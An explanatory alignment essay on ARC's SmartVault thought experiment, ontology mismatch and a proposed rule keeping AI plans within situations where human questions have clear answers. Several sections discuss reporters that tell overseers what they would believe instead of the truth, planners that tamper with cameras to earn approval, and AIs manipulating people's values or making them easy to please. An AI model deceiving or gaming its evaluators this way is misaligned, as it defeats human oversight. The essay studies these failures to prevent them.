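# Keeping AI plans within situations where human questions have clear answers

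## How a question can lose its answer when the world changes

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Much of it assumes that people can judge an outcome by asking ordinary questions about it, such as whether the patient is alive, whether the money is still in the account, or whether the man on the screen is the one who left home that morning. These questions have clear answers because the world mostly changes in familiar ways. A strange enough change could leave one of them with no correct answer, even for someone who knew every fact about what had happened. A powerful AI that searches through plans no person would think of could cause such changes as a side effect of doing its job.

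One proposal is to keep the AI away from situations where human questions no longer have clear answers. A standard thought experiment in alignment research shows what this proposal is meant to prevent and what it does not address.

### The diamond vault

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to extract what an AI has learned that people have not. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators (locks, doors and other moving parts). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

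The AI starts with a predictor and a planner. The predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The planner searches over many sequences and carries out one whose forecast video people would rate highly. People can follow a few of these sequences step by step, but most are far too complicated, so the owner judges those by the video alone.

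A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce the same reassuring video as a plan that stops the thief. Christiano and colleagues would install more cameras but would not rely on them, since a strong enough planner may find a way around those too. They hope to use what the predictor knows. If it correctly predicts the picture from a hacked camera, then the hacking must be represented somewhere in its world model, the internal representation it uses to work out what will happen. So they add a third part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

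The reporter needs training, and people can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand. Suppose they use scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's world model into human concepts and answers from the result. A human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast video to work out what a person looking at them would believe, and gives that answer. In easy scenes people's beliefs are true, so the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same scores. If the people labelling the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

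The direct translator and the human simulator can give different answers when a plan leads to events that the people watching can't detect. Suppose a thief has rigged the camera to always show the diamond in place, and has then taken the diamond. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no", because the predictor's world model places it in the thief's bag. The human simulator answers "yes", because the video shows a diamond on a pedestal. A planner that seeks a "yes" from the human simulator therefore does equally well by fooling people or by guarding the diamond.

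Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formally defined the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one that the AI's own causal model makes most probable. They prove that flawless feedback during training cannot guarantee an honest AI if the evaluator would err anywhere outside training and the training method does not favor one equally capable AI over another. Their proof assumes that the AI and its developers share one set of variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, so no question in their setting can lose its answer.

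### Translating between two pictures of the world

The direct translator's job is hard because it has to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and the two may use different categories. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement, describes learning how to do this mapping as the core difficulty. A difference between the categories in an AI's model and those people use is called an ontology mismatch.

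Some mismatches are harmless. A person keeps track of the diamond with a few coarse options: inside the vault, inside a robber's pack, or out of the country. The predictor might have no entry for "the diamond", only a record of what occupies each position (x, y, z) in space. To translate between the two, we go through the positions, find the one that contains the diamond, and check which of the person's options covers it.

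Christiano and colleagues also describe an AI that represents the world as fundamental fields in constant flux, while its overseers think of rigid objects that stay put. Someone asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. Nothing in the fields is labelled as a chair, and nothing in them stands still for a minute. The AI ought to answer "yes" all the same, because the persistence of the chair is what explains, in the person's model, why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. The mismatch is deep and the question still has a perfectly good answer. (The mismatches that worry Christiano and colleagues most are messier than this, with an AI reasoning in ways that people would not even recognise as abstractions.)

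Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify the translating functions, "or even why we should expect them to exist". Informally, they describe a correct translation as two steps, first from the predictor's model to reality and then from reality to the human model. Both steps work for the vault on an ordinary day. But the second step fails if the human model has no way to represent what reality now contains, however good the predictor is.

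In a toy example, a translation between an agent's new and old models of the world works for most questions but fails for one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc wrote a program to find the translation from the new model to the old one that best preserves what each movement does and what the agent sees. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, and the place beside each end matched its old counterpart. The middle place matched the old second place with a weight of 0.503 and the old third place with 0.496.

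An agent that is quite sure it is standing in the middle still gets these two numbers, so they don't measure uncertainty about where it is. They are split because the old corridor had no place two steps from both ends. The agent can keep its goal, because "at the right-hand end" has a clear meaning in the new corridor. If its goal had been to stand in the old second place, the old model would not settle whether the middle counts as that place.

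### Answers that nobody knows and answers that do not exist

A determinate question has a correct answer in the situation it concerns, whether or not anyone knows it. An indeterminate case is a situation where the question's meaning and all the facts together don't determine an answer.

Ignorance is easy to mistake for indeterminacy, because both can leave a person unable to answer a question. In *Unanswerable Questions* (The Philosopher, 1935), the philosopher Moritz Schlick gave an example of ignorance, the question of what Plato did on his fiftieth birthday. Plato did something that day, so the question has a determinate answer, and nobody can find it only because no notes of the day survive. An indeterminate question is which of three women is a child's mother when one produced the egg, another carried the pregnancy and the third brought the child up. Everybody involved may know the whole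 story, and searching the records further would not help.

The question "is the diamond in the vault?" can run into either kind of trouble, or neither. Here it is in six situations.

| What happens | Is the diamond in the vault? | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| A guard moves the diamond to another shelf in the vault | Yes | Clear |
| A guard rotates it on its pedestal | Yes | Clear |
| A thief replaces it with a fake behind a tampered camera | No | Clear but hidden from people |
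| A cutter splits it in two and leaves both halves in the vault | Yes to some people, no to others | Without a settled answer |
| A mill grinds it to dust, which stays in the vault | No | Clear |
| A machine takes it apart atom by atom and rebuilds it in the same place | Nothing decides | Without a settled answer |

Two of these cases are open to dispute. In the mill case, "diamond" can mean a mineral or a stone. Diamond dust is still the mineral, so the answer might seem to remain "yes", but the owner of a vault is asking about a stone. The owner can clear up this ambiguity by saying which is meant, so it should not count as indeterminacy.

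If the stone has been split, it is less clear whether the diamond is still in the vault. Many owners would say that it is there in two pieces. Others would say that they used to have one diamond and now have two different ones, and an insurer might take either view depending on the policy. Such cases are ordinary, since cutters have always divided stones. People already manage a certain number of indeterminate cases, mostly because they can anticipate them and agree on a convention when money is at stake.

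The vault plainly holds no diamond while the atoms lie apart, and once they are reassembled it plainly holds one with the same weight, cut and flaws. No convention settles whether this is the owner's diamond, brought back, or a new one made from the old one's material, because nobody has ever had to apply the word "same" to such a thing. Christiano and colleagues make a related distinction when they set out what would count as a failure of the reporter. They treat quickly swapping the diamond for a fake as a central example of undetectable robbery. They consider replacing its atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years a non-central example, and they do not rest their argument on it.

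Better reporting solves the problem of the fake diamond but not that of the rebuilt one. With the fake, a direct translator gives the owner all the missing information. Now suppose the planner finds a new defence against burglars. Every evening it takes the diamond apart, keeps the atoms in sealed canisters overnight, and rebuilds the stone before the owner arrives. The human simulator approves because the morning video looks fine. A direct translator could tell the owner about the canisters if the owner thought to ask, but it has no correct answer to the question "is the diamond in the vault?" at nine in the morning. A reporter trained to say only "yes" or "no" will still give one of those answers, depending on accidents of its training. The planner will treat a "yes" as approval, just as it would if the diamond had never left its pedestal.

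If a machine takes apart and rebuilds a diamond, most owners would not care whether it is still the same diamond. It matters much more whether a person is still alive after the machine takes her apart and rebuilds her.

### Why ordinary words have no rule for such cases

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this feature of language "open texture" in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. He asked whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his claim that most empirical concepts "are not delimited in all possible directions". People draw the boundaries of a word only as far as they need to, such as by distinguishing gold from other metals and from alloys. Shapiro and Roberts add that many words also rest on unstated assumptions,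 for instance that cats do not revive or that the woman who bears a child also produced the egg. When such an assumption fails, past usage doesn't settle whether the word applies. A more careful definition cannot close every gap in advance, since whoever writes it would have to foresee them all. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The objection is fair for the cat example, where it is easy to confuse what the animal is with how anyone could be sure. It does not apply to the definition that Shapiro and Roberts draw from Waismann, which concerns whether the established use of a word would decide the matter if all the facts were given.

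A more serious objection is that nature sets the boundaries of some words. On a view common among philosophers since the 1970s, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying structure of ordinary gold, so scientists can discover whether a strange new sample is gold even if nobody had anticipated such a sample when using the word. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view. If it is right, and also holds for "diamond", a crystal of carbon atoms in a known arrangement, then chemists can establish that the rebuilt stone is diamond. They still can't establish that it is the stone the owner locked up, because no fact about carbon bears on that. Nature also doesn't set the boundaries of words for made things, such as "chair", "house" and, surely, "vault". The objection therefore reduces the number of indeterminate cases but doesn't eliminate them.

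Shapiro and Roberts describe several ways people deal with a case their words don't cover. People can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". What they choose depends on what they want the word for. An AI that dismantles the diamond and then reports it safe has made that choice for the owner, probably without anything in its training to indicate that there was a choice.

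Christiano and colleagues limit their project to questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer is unambiguous, and they call this narrow elicitation. The proposal applies a similar limit to what the AI does. A powerful AI should avoid creating situations where the questions people care about no longer have clear answers, unless people have first agreed to enter those situations.

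## Whether clear questions alone are enough for safety

Narrow elicitation does not require the AI to explain ideas that are new to people or settle questions that the facts leave open. Important events may also be happening that people have no way to ask about. Christiano and colleagues accept these limits, and would be content for the AI to attribute such events to chance. But they argue in an appendix to their report that these limited answers may be enough to deploy a powerful AI safely. If they are right, an AI that stays within situations where human questions have clear answers gives up little that safety requires.

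### The argument that good futures are clear ones

The argument has four steps:

1. A future is going well enough if people stay safe and have room to grow wiser, because they can work out later what they want.
2. In such a future, whether people are alive, healthy and happy is not a borderline matter.
3. So if it has become ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.
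4. So the AI does not need to give correct answers in ambiguous cases.

The SmartVault's AI has to keep the diamond safe until its owner decides what to do with it, which it can do without knowing what the diamond is for. Christiano and colleagues want powerful AI to do much the same for people. Some questions, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally, might require concepts that nobody has yet, so people today can't usefully ask even an honest AI about them. They can leave such questions to their later selves, who can do the same with whatever they still don't understand. In the meantime, the AI mostly waits and meets the basic moral standards of today. This works only if people are content with such a future and an AI can keep them safe without falling behind less careful rivals, both of which Christiano and colleagues list as assumptions.

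If good futures never leave it ambiguous whether people are alive, then a future that does leave it ambiguous isn't a good one. That inference is valid, but the argument depends almost entirely on its premise that good futures contain no borderline cases of life and health, and that premise is open to counterexamples.

The conclusion is also a little too permissive. An AI that is allowed to be wrong about ambiguous cases can do harm by answering "yes" to them. As with the dismantled diamond, the planner would treat the "yes" as approval, and a careless "yes" to "are the people alive?" would let through futures that people were supposed to reject. So the AI doesn't have to get ambiguous cases right, but it must not present them as clear. To get this behavior, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the AI about causes.

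"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says there is a "good chance" that narrow elicitation is sufficient, but doesn't put a number on it. Christiano's 50% estimate elsewhere in the report is for a different question, whether anyone can solve the elicitation problem in the worst case. The report favors starting with the narrow problem even if solving it turns out not to be sufficient, because it comes first, and suggests that most readers focus on that reason. It also says that good answers would not remove every danger. People might use the answers to build a flawless reward signal, train an AI on it, and still end up with one that behaves well in training and seeks power afterwards.

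They also assume honest answers, which is a strong assumption given the impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues. Even a direct translator might not be enough. *Is ELK enough?*, a post that came out of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes cases where the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains everything needed to work it out. With some reasonable predictor designs, the answer to "is the diamond in the vault?" would still be "yes" wherever the diamond was. If this objection holds, problems arise even in clear cases, well before any concept becomes ambiguous.

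### Asking why people look normal

Suppose the forecast video shows people leading ordinary lives. The obvious explanation is that the AI met their needs, they carried on as usual, and working cameras recorded them. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same video:

- The data may not come from the camera at all, or the camera's light sensors may have failed.
- The camera may be pointing at a moving picture of a person.
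- The figures may be automata, or actors whom someone has trained to look happy.
- The original people may still be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

One could try to rule these out by defining "person" precisely and having the AI check for the right arrangements of atoms. But the word has an open texture, so any definition would leave gaps. Christiano and colleagues propose to ask the AI why the figures look as they do, and whether the reason is the ordinary one. The AI may be vague about the alternative. Suppose someone kidnaps a man and leaves a double in his place, using technology nobody understands. The AI could acceptably say that the resemblance "just happened by chance", but not that this is the same man, who looks the same because people don't change much in a day.

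This is a promising thing to ask about because faking a scene takes extra work. A screen in front of a camera could show anything, so it shows a family eating breakfast only if someone made it do so. If the camera is filming a real family, no one had to set up a false image. The predictor presumably represents this extra work, as it would represent a hacked camera, but whether a machine could reliably find that representation is a separate problem.

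Questions about causes can keep clear answers when questions about identity lose them. Suppose someone sits on a chair at 7:05. A moment later an intruder swaps it for an identical one, and at 7:06 the sitter asks whether it is the same chair. It isn't, and the AI would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Now suppose the intruder instead replaces the chair a tiny piece at a time over the same minute. People may disagree about whether the result is the same chair, but it is still plainly false that nothing has happened to it. It looks the same because someone chose matching pieces.

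The same reasoning applies to the rebuilt diamond. The question "Is it the same stone?" has no answer, but "Why does it look the same?" does. A machine put the old atoms back in the same pattern. An owner who is told this can decide whether to accept it. Asking about causes doesn't settle what "same" means, but it prevents the AI from making the decision for the owner without telling anyone.

Christiano and colleagues use the example of a strawberry to push the method further back in time. Suppose that people ask an AI to produce a strawberry on a plate, and it builds one from scratch. The researchers don't expect "is that really a strawberry?" to have a correct answer, since nobody has settled which patterns of atoms count. People who care about the difference can ask where the thing came from. If it came from a strawberry plant, they can ask about the plant too. The AI might have made the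 plant with the correct DNA, and then it is just as unclear whether the plant counts. Ordinarily, the plant grew from a seed, and the seed came from another strawberry plant. People keep asking until they reach a plant that was growing before the AI had done anything strange, which was undoubtedly a strawberry plant. Each step from there to the plate is of a kind people know, such as a seed growing or a plant bearing fruit, so nobody has to judge an arrangement of atoms. For the strawberry built from scratch, the questioning stops at the first step, because the best explanation in human terms is that some atoms happened to come together or that something incomprehensible occurred.

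A method like this checks how something came to exist, not how good it is. It would reject the artificial strawberry even if it were indistinguishable from a grown one and just as good to eat. That is tolerable if the aim is to keep people safe and a false alarm only means losing a strawberry, but it is less tolerable when the thing with the unusual history is a person.

The method also depends on how good people's own explanations are. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill with the flu after a party. If asked whether miasma was present, the AI ought to say yes, because something real connects the ten cases and "miasma" is the only name these people have for it. If a poisoner had instead made the same ten guests ill one by one, the AI ought to say there was no miasma. Christiano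 and colleagues think these answers are intuitively right, but they wouldn't rely on them, because the theory of miasma isn't rich enough to make unambiguous statements. Questions about chairs and seeds are safer. It is less clear whether questions about happiness are, because the theory people use to explain one another's moods and choices may be more like the theory of miasma than like what they know about carpentry.

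In the last of these examples, Bob has tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because one of the machines altered the electrical field in a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the AI's explanation. People have no account of why Bob would say 7 and not 4, so the machine's influence doesn't conflict with anything they believe. They already treat the chemistry of neurons as noise, and can treat the machine the same way. Then Alice asks him for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". People do have an account of this answer, which is that Bob learned the fact, remembers it and is inclined to answer honestly. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and moves his neurons to match, it is unambiguously wrong to say that he answered because he learned it in school.

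The AI has to tell people about a machine only if the machine replaces something they have an explanation for. Christiano and colleagues don't even require the AI to warn a person that their neurons are full of devices that could influence when the neurons fire but currently do very little.

### Changes that people might welcome

The claim that something has gone wrong is easy to accept when doubles replace people or someone hollows out Bob's brain, but harder to defend for changes a person might ask for.

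Electrodes in the brain already steady the hands of some people with Parkinson's disease, and nobody thinks this makes it unclear whether they are alive. A later implant might store facts and supply them as quickly as memory does. If a woman with this implant says "Paris" when somebody asks for the capital of France, one could say that she knows the answer, since she can always produce it, or that she has merely looked it up very fast. Physically she is close to Bob with the machine in his head, but she chose the device and can tell anyone who asks what it does. "Her implant supplied the word" is a clear and true explanation. The implant makes it unclear whether she "knows" the answer, and perhaps whether she is "healthy" if she could no longer manage without it, but the causal history is still clear, and it is hard to see that anything has gone wrong.

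Gradual neural replacement is a more serious case. Suppose a woman has a disease that kills neurons, and surgeons replace the dying ones with artificial parts that respond to signals in the same way. They replace a small number each night for years, until none of the original cells are left. As in the chair example, there is a clear answer about the cause. She talks and jokes as before because engineers matched each part to the cell it replaced, and it would be false to say that nothing has happened to her. But her family will also want to know whether she is still alive and still herself, and further facts about the parts may not settle that. Christiano and colleagues remark that they don't much care whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, but few families could feel that way about her.

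Her case also shows what is wrong with treating ambiguity as failure. Without the treatment, she will be unambiguously dead in a few years. An AI that rejects every plan after which "is she alive?" has no clear answer would reject the treatment and let her die, since the question has a clear answer once she is dead. Someone could reply that the disease is itself a failure, but that doesn't help anyone choose between treating her and letting her die. Choosing requires ranking an ambiguous outcome against a clearly bad one, and the argument was supposed to make such rankings unnecessary.

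Mind uploading, in which a computer runs a detailed simulation of a scanned brain, raises two problems. Whether the simulation is the same person may have no answer, especially if someone starts two copies. There may well be a fact about whether it has any experiences, but nobody knows how to discover it, just as with what Plato did on his fiftieth birthday. Asking what causes the simulation's behavior doesn't help with this second problem, because the correct explanation of its cheerful conversation is that the program reproduces what the person's brain used to do, whether or not it experiences anything. People might still reasonably want to be uploaded if the alternative is death.

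So the claim that good futures contain no borderline cases of life and health is probably false if it allows no exceptions. But a defender has some answers that preserve much of the claim.

The best reply is that the claim concerns the time before people have made up their minds. The AI is supposed to wait while people work out what they want, and they may eventually decide that they want neural replacement. If "alive" becomes ambiguous before anyone has decided that, the ambiguity is strong evidence of trouble, but it is very weak evidence if people freely chose the change after long thought. The proposal to keep an AI's plans within clear situations, which we can call the determinacy rule, therefore makes an exception for changes that people have approved.

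A defender can add that approval can be traced back to a clear case, as the strawberry can be traced back to the old plant. The woman with the disease can consent to the treatment before the surgeons replace the first neuron, when nobody doubts who she is. The difficulty comes with later decisions, when it is unclear whether she is still the person entitled to make them. Others could make them for her, and Christiano and colleagues allow people to hand their decisions to someone other than their future selves. This works while there are plenty of unaltered people, but it would not work if nearly everyone had the treatment.

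Under a policy of waiting, some people would die before they could be uploaded. The defender might also say that waiting does no harm because anyone who stays alive can still be uploaded next century, but that helps only the young and healthy. This objection to the policy is serious but limited. Christiano and colleagues mainly want to prevent a powerful AI from permanently taking control away from humanity, and an AI that was too slow to permit a treatment would not have done that.

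The weaker claim that remains is that something has gone wrong if it becomes ambiguous whether people are alive or healthy and nobody has approved the change that made it so. This is plausible, and it is nearly all that is needed to argue that clear questions are enough for safety. But the argument now depends heavily on the approval being the person's own.

### Manipulation that leaves every clear answer good

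Christiano and colleagues concede that clear questions alone don't protect people. Someone asking about himself 24 hours from now can find out that he has eaten and that nobody has shot him. He may not be able to find out that he spent the evening with someone who cleverly talked him into a position he wouldn't really endorse. A stranger possibility is a virus that changes his behaviour too slightly for anyone to notice but completely changes his values over the years.

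Their main example is an advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second ad for one particular man to watch. Five years later, the man concludes that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He is alive and well, and no one has touched his neurons. If he examines the thinking that led him to paperclips, he finds nothing wrong with it. If his AI judges outcomes by what he concludes after reflection, it will count this as a success and help him make more paperclips.

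Narrow elicitation fails here for the same reason that it accepts Bob's "7". The man has no theory of how one ad rather than another affects his values over five years, so he treats the effect as noise. An AI that answers "chance" therefore meets narrow elicitation's standard. It can tell him whether the happy people on a screen are really alive, even if he wouldn't understand why they are. But it can't distinguish what he regards as noise from a clever plan that works in ways he doesn't understand. The simplest remedy would be to ask the AI whether anything he wouldn't approve of had influenced him, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they explore could ever get an honest answer to such an ambitious question.

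They suggest using the fact that manipulation is rare unless someone chooses their actions with great care. Before the man sees anything, he faces many possible ads and has no strong preference among them. Each ad leads to a different future self, and beforehand all these selves look equally good to him. Almost all of them would think a world devoted to paperclips is bad. The AI should therefore judge outcomes by the average opinion of these selves, not by the opinion of the self he happens to become.

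Some made-up numbers show the effect. Say there are n possible ads, and let Uᵢ(x) be how highly the self who saw ad i would rate outcome x, from 0 to 1. The AI scores the outcome by the average:

V(x) = (U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x)) / n

If a thousand selves each see a different ad, and one rates the paperclip world at 1 while the other 999 rate it at 0, that world's average score is 0.001. An AI gains nothing by arranging for the man to see the one effective ad, because the average already includes the selves who saw the other ads. This holds even if nobody understands how the ad works or knows there was any manipulation.

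This approach is elegant but fragile. Christiano and colleagues call it their current best guess and expect "a ton of complications" in making it precise. For example, the average has to include the right alternatives. If the man's own AI is choosing the ad, the alternatives are the other ads it considered. If an outside marketer is choosing, the AI has to work out what else the marketer might have done, and it is unclear whether the AI is capable of this or whether people could get the answers from it. Christiano and colleagues think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem after someone has solved narrow elicitation. The approach also relies on ads that would convert the man being rare. If so many marketers are selling paperclips that 600 of the thousand ads would convert him, the paperclip world scores 0.6, and averaging favors the outcome the marketers want.

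Suppose the man's own AI earns a high score when people in the future are pleased with what it has achieved for them. It might find it much easier to make them easy to please than to achieve anything. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues propose having each possible future judged by someone who doesn't live in it, so that making the inhabitants easy to please doesn't raise the AI's score. They note several serious complications, including that the judge may have different preferences from everybody who has to live there.

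The most awkward case for averaging involves no manipulator. Suppose people can reason well only in air of a certain composition and pressure, and that in slightly different air they go mad, too slowly for anyone to notice. An AI considers what a person would think in a thousand kinds of air. He goes mad in nearly all of them, so the average opinion is a mad one, and his sane opinion is the outlier, as the paperclip enthusiast's was. Averaging can't distinguish a condition that good thinking depends on from an adversary's trick, because in both cases one special circumstance leads to an unusual conclusion.

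Christiano and colleagues respond by letting arguments override the average, in particular the argument that one situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. They don't let the default outcome override it, because the default may include manipulation by other people. This approach resembles the determinacy rule but would exclude different things. If a man breathes the wrong air, the answers to "is he alive?" and "is he the same man?" are a clear "yes" for years. A plan could therefore stay well within situations where questions have clear answers and still ruin the judgment of the people asking them.

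Averaging also removes good influences. Suppose on one evening out of a thousand the man runs into a friend, who gives him an excellent argument for changing how he lives. Averaging discards the friend's influence along with the marketer's. He can avoid this by deciding beforehand that he wants to hear his friend's arguments, but then he has to know which friends are helping him rather than manipulating him.

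There may be no principled way to separate good counsel from manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes reviews attempts in the alignment literature and finds none that solves the problem. One of them, a stopgap from Max Harms, compares what a person values with what he would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and penalises any difference. Byrnes objects that even a plain true fact can change what someone wants, though he added after a reply from Harms that this may be an overstatement. Another idea is an AI that gives people information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks such an AI would be bad at explaining anything difficult, because a good teacher cares whether the pupil understands, and what people believe is connected to what they want.

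Byrnes explains these failures by the way people ordinarily judge whether someone was manipulated. They trace an action back to the free will that started it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the action back to Bob. But this treats a person's will as uncaused, when all real desires have causes in biology and circumstances. The better an observer can model someone, the less sense this tracing makes, and a powerful AI would model people very well.

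If Byrnes is right, "did anyone manipulate him?" is closer to a question about miasma than to one about a chair. It has a clear answer when Bob lies about the button, but perhaps none when somebody chooses a true fact for its effect on the listener. People therefore can't close the gap by adding manipulation to the list of clear questions. They could add a narrower question that has a clear answer, such as whether anyone lied to him, but the marketer with the ten-second ad may never have had to lie.

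## What the rule requires of a plan

Before an AI can apply the determinacy rule to a plan, its designers have to decide which questions the rule covers, whether it covers the whole plan or only the result, and what the AI should do with a plan that breaks it. The reporter also needs an answer other than "yes" and "no".

### Questions that can lack an answer

*Implications of automated ontology identification* is a forum post that responds to ARC's request for feedback on its report. It assumes that a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault at the end?" has a correct "yes" or "no" answer in every case in some set. The post calls a reporter conservative if it never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no". A conservative reporter may answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes", so one that always answers "no" is conservative but useless. A useful reporter must also answer "yes"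 in at least one case outside the easy ones that people can label.

The post mentions diamonds split in two or ground to dust, and deals with them by restricting the set of cases or requiring a more precise question. One reader replied: "I don't see why the platonic "true" function has to be total." A total function gives an output for every input, while a partial function may not. The reader's example was a diamond that a machine takes apart and rebuilds. A reporter could recognise the easy cases, solve some hard ones that have an answer, and return "ambiguous" for the rest. A planner looking for a "yes" would then steer towards situations where the diamond is clearly safe. Similarly, people don't need to decide which arrangements of molecules count as a person before they can aim for a future where nobody is burning in a volcano.

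Another reader of the same post objected that the set should never have included ambiguous cases. Excluding them simplifies the theory but doesn't help with planning, because a planner that searches widely will find plans that lead outside the set, and the reporter still has to output something when it does.

The partial function is easy to write down. For a question q and a situation s, let f(q, s) be the correct answer, which is "yes", "no" or undefined. The determinate range of a list of questions L is then

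D(L) = all situations s in which f(q, s) is defined for every question q in L.

A cautious reporter must answer "yes" only where f is "yes" and "no" only where f is "no", and otherwise answer "unclear". It may call a clear case unclear, though the owner loses some good plans as a result. The reader who proposed the partial function admitted that they might have no test for which cases are ambiguous. Whether a reporter could have one is a separate problem.

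The notation draws a sharp line around the situations where a question has an answer, but ordinary words don't. If a cutter trims a chip off the diamond, what remains is still the diamond. If he cuts it in half, people disagree about whether it is, and no single shaving takes it from the first case to the second. A reporter should therefore start answering "unclear" somewhat before the point where people would disagree.

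As with Plato's fiftieth birthday, not knowing an answer doesn't make a case "unclear". If a thief has an even chance of getting in tonight, the chances of "yes" and "no" are 0.5 each and the chance of "unclear" is zero. Research on elicitation doesn't always separate unknown answers from unclear cases. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests methods on questions that are "too difficult or ambiguous" for a model to answer decisively, and looks for confidence scores that help distinguish these from questions the model can answer. The vault's owner could not tell from a low score whether the model was unsure if burglars would get in or unsure what counts as a "diamond".

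### Three plans for one diamond

A plan satisfies the determinacy rule if its chance of leading to a situation outside D(L) is at most a small number ε, or if people have approved that departure in advance. The AI then chooses among the plans that pass by whatever standard it was already using.

Suppose the owner's question is "Is the diamond safe?" and the AI has three plans. It can lock the door. It can move the diamond to a deeper chamber with unfamiliar machinery, which might rearrange some of the stone on the way. Or it can record the position of every atom, dismantle the stone, and keep the record so that someone can rebuild it later. Under the last plan, the vault plainly contains no diamond, but whether the diamond is "safe" is unclear, since the owner can have one back on request. The chances in the table are invented, and the three columns on the right give each plan's score under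 different ways of treating "unclear".

| Plan | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear counts as yes | Unclear counts as no | Unclear capped at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Move it with unfamiliar machinery | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 | Rejected |
| Store it as data | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | Rejected |

If "unclear" counts as "yes", the AI turns the diamond into data, as it might with a reporter that can give only two answers. The AI uses the machinery if "unclear" counts as "no", and it locks the door if there is a cap of 0.01.

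The cap is the strictest of these and the hardest to justify here. The machinery gives a better chance of a clear "yes" than the locked door and half the chance of a clear "no". An owner who still prefers the door must think an unclear outcome is worse than a theft. A penalty shows by how much:

Score = P(yes) − λ × P(unclear)

A safe diamond is worth 1 and a stolen one 0, so setting λ to −1 counts "unclear" as "yes", and setting it to 0 counts "unclear" as "no". The door scores highest only when λ is above 1.5, which makes an unclear outcome worth less than −1.5. Few owners would consider an unclear outcome that much worse than a theft.

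There are better reasons for a cap than dislike of ambiguity. First, the figure of 0.02 comes from the AI's forecast of what unfamiliar machinery will do, and this is the kind of forecast that is least trustworthy. Second, a machine strange enough to make "Is the diamond safe?" unclear may also make questions unclear that nobody thought to ask. Both reasons are much stronger when the machinery acts on people. But a cap is crude. It treats a plan with a 0.011 chance of an unclear outcome the same as one with a 0.99 chance, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 would be enough to let the AI choose the machinery.

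Counting "unclear" as "no" is gentler, but it fails when "no" is the answer people want. If the owner asks "Has anyone been hurt?", an unclear answer would be counted as good news. The designers have to count "unclear" as whichever answer people don't want, so they must specify that answer in advance for every question on the list.

A ban on unclear outcomes would deny treatment to the woman whose neurons are dying. So would a penalty, since it ranks the unclear outcome below death. Counting "unclear" as "no" makes treatment and death equal, so something trivial, such as the cost of the operation, could decide between them. Only the version that allows for approval gives a sensible result, because the AI can ask her. The request for approval is therefore essential to the rule, though it raises difficult questions about whom to ask and what to tell them.

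### Which moments count

Suppose doctors could cool a patient until all activity in her brain stopped, keep her like that for ten years while they looked for a cure, and then wake her. She would clearly be alive afterwards, but it may be unclear whether she is alive during those ten years. A rule that covers only the final situation would permit this plan, while a rule that covers every step would forbid it unless someone approves.

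The final-state version looks more reasonable in her case, but it depends on the plan reaching its end. If the power fails in the fourth year, or the AI's owners switch it off, the patient is left in a condition nobody knows how to describe. The end of a plan is also an arbitrary date. If the test checks only how things stand on Friday, the vault's AI can pass by building a machine that starts dismantling diamonds on Saturday.

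Covering every step also creates a problem, because ordinary life contains short periods of unclarity. For some minutes it may be arguable whether a dying person is dead yet, and a ban without exceptions would keep the AI out of hospitals. The designers could allow brief and familiar lapses, or they could keep the final-state version and put questions about the past on the list. For example, the answer on Friday to "Has anyone died since Monday?" depends on everything in between, so it may be unclear if it was unclear on Wednesday whether a patient was alive.

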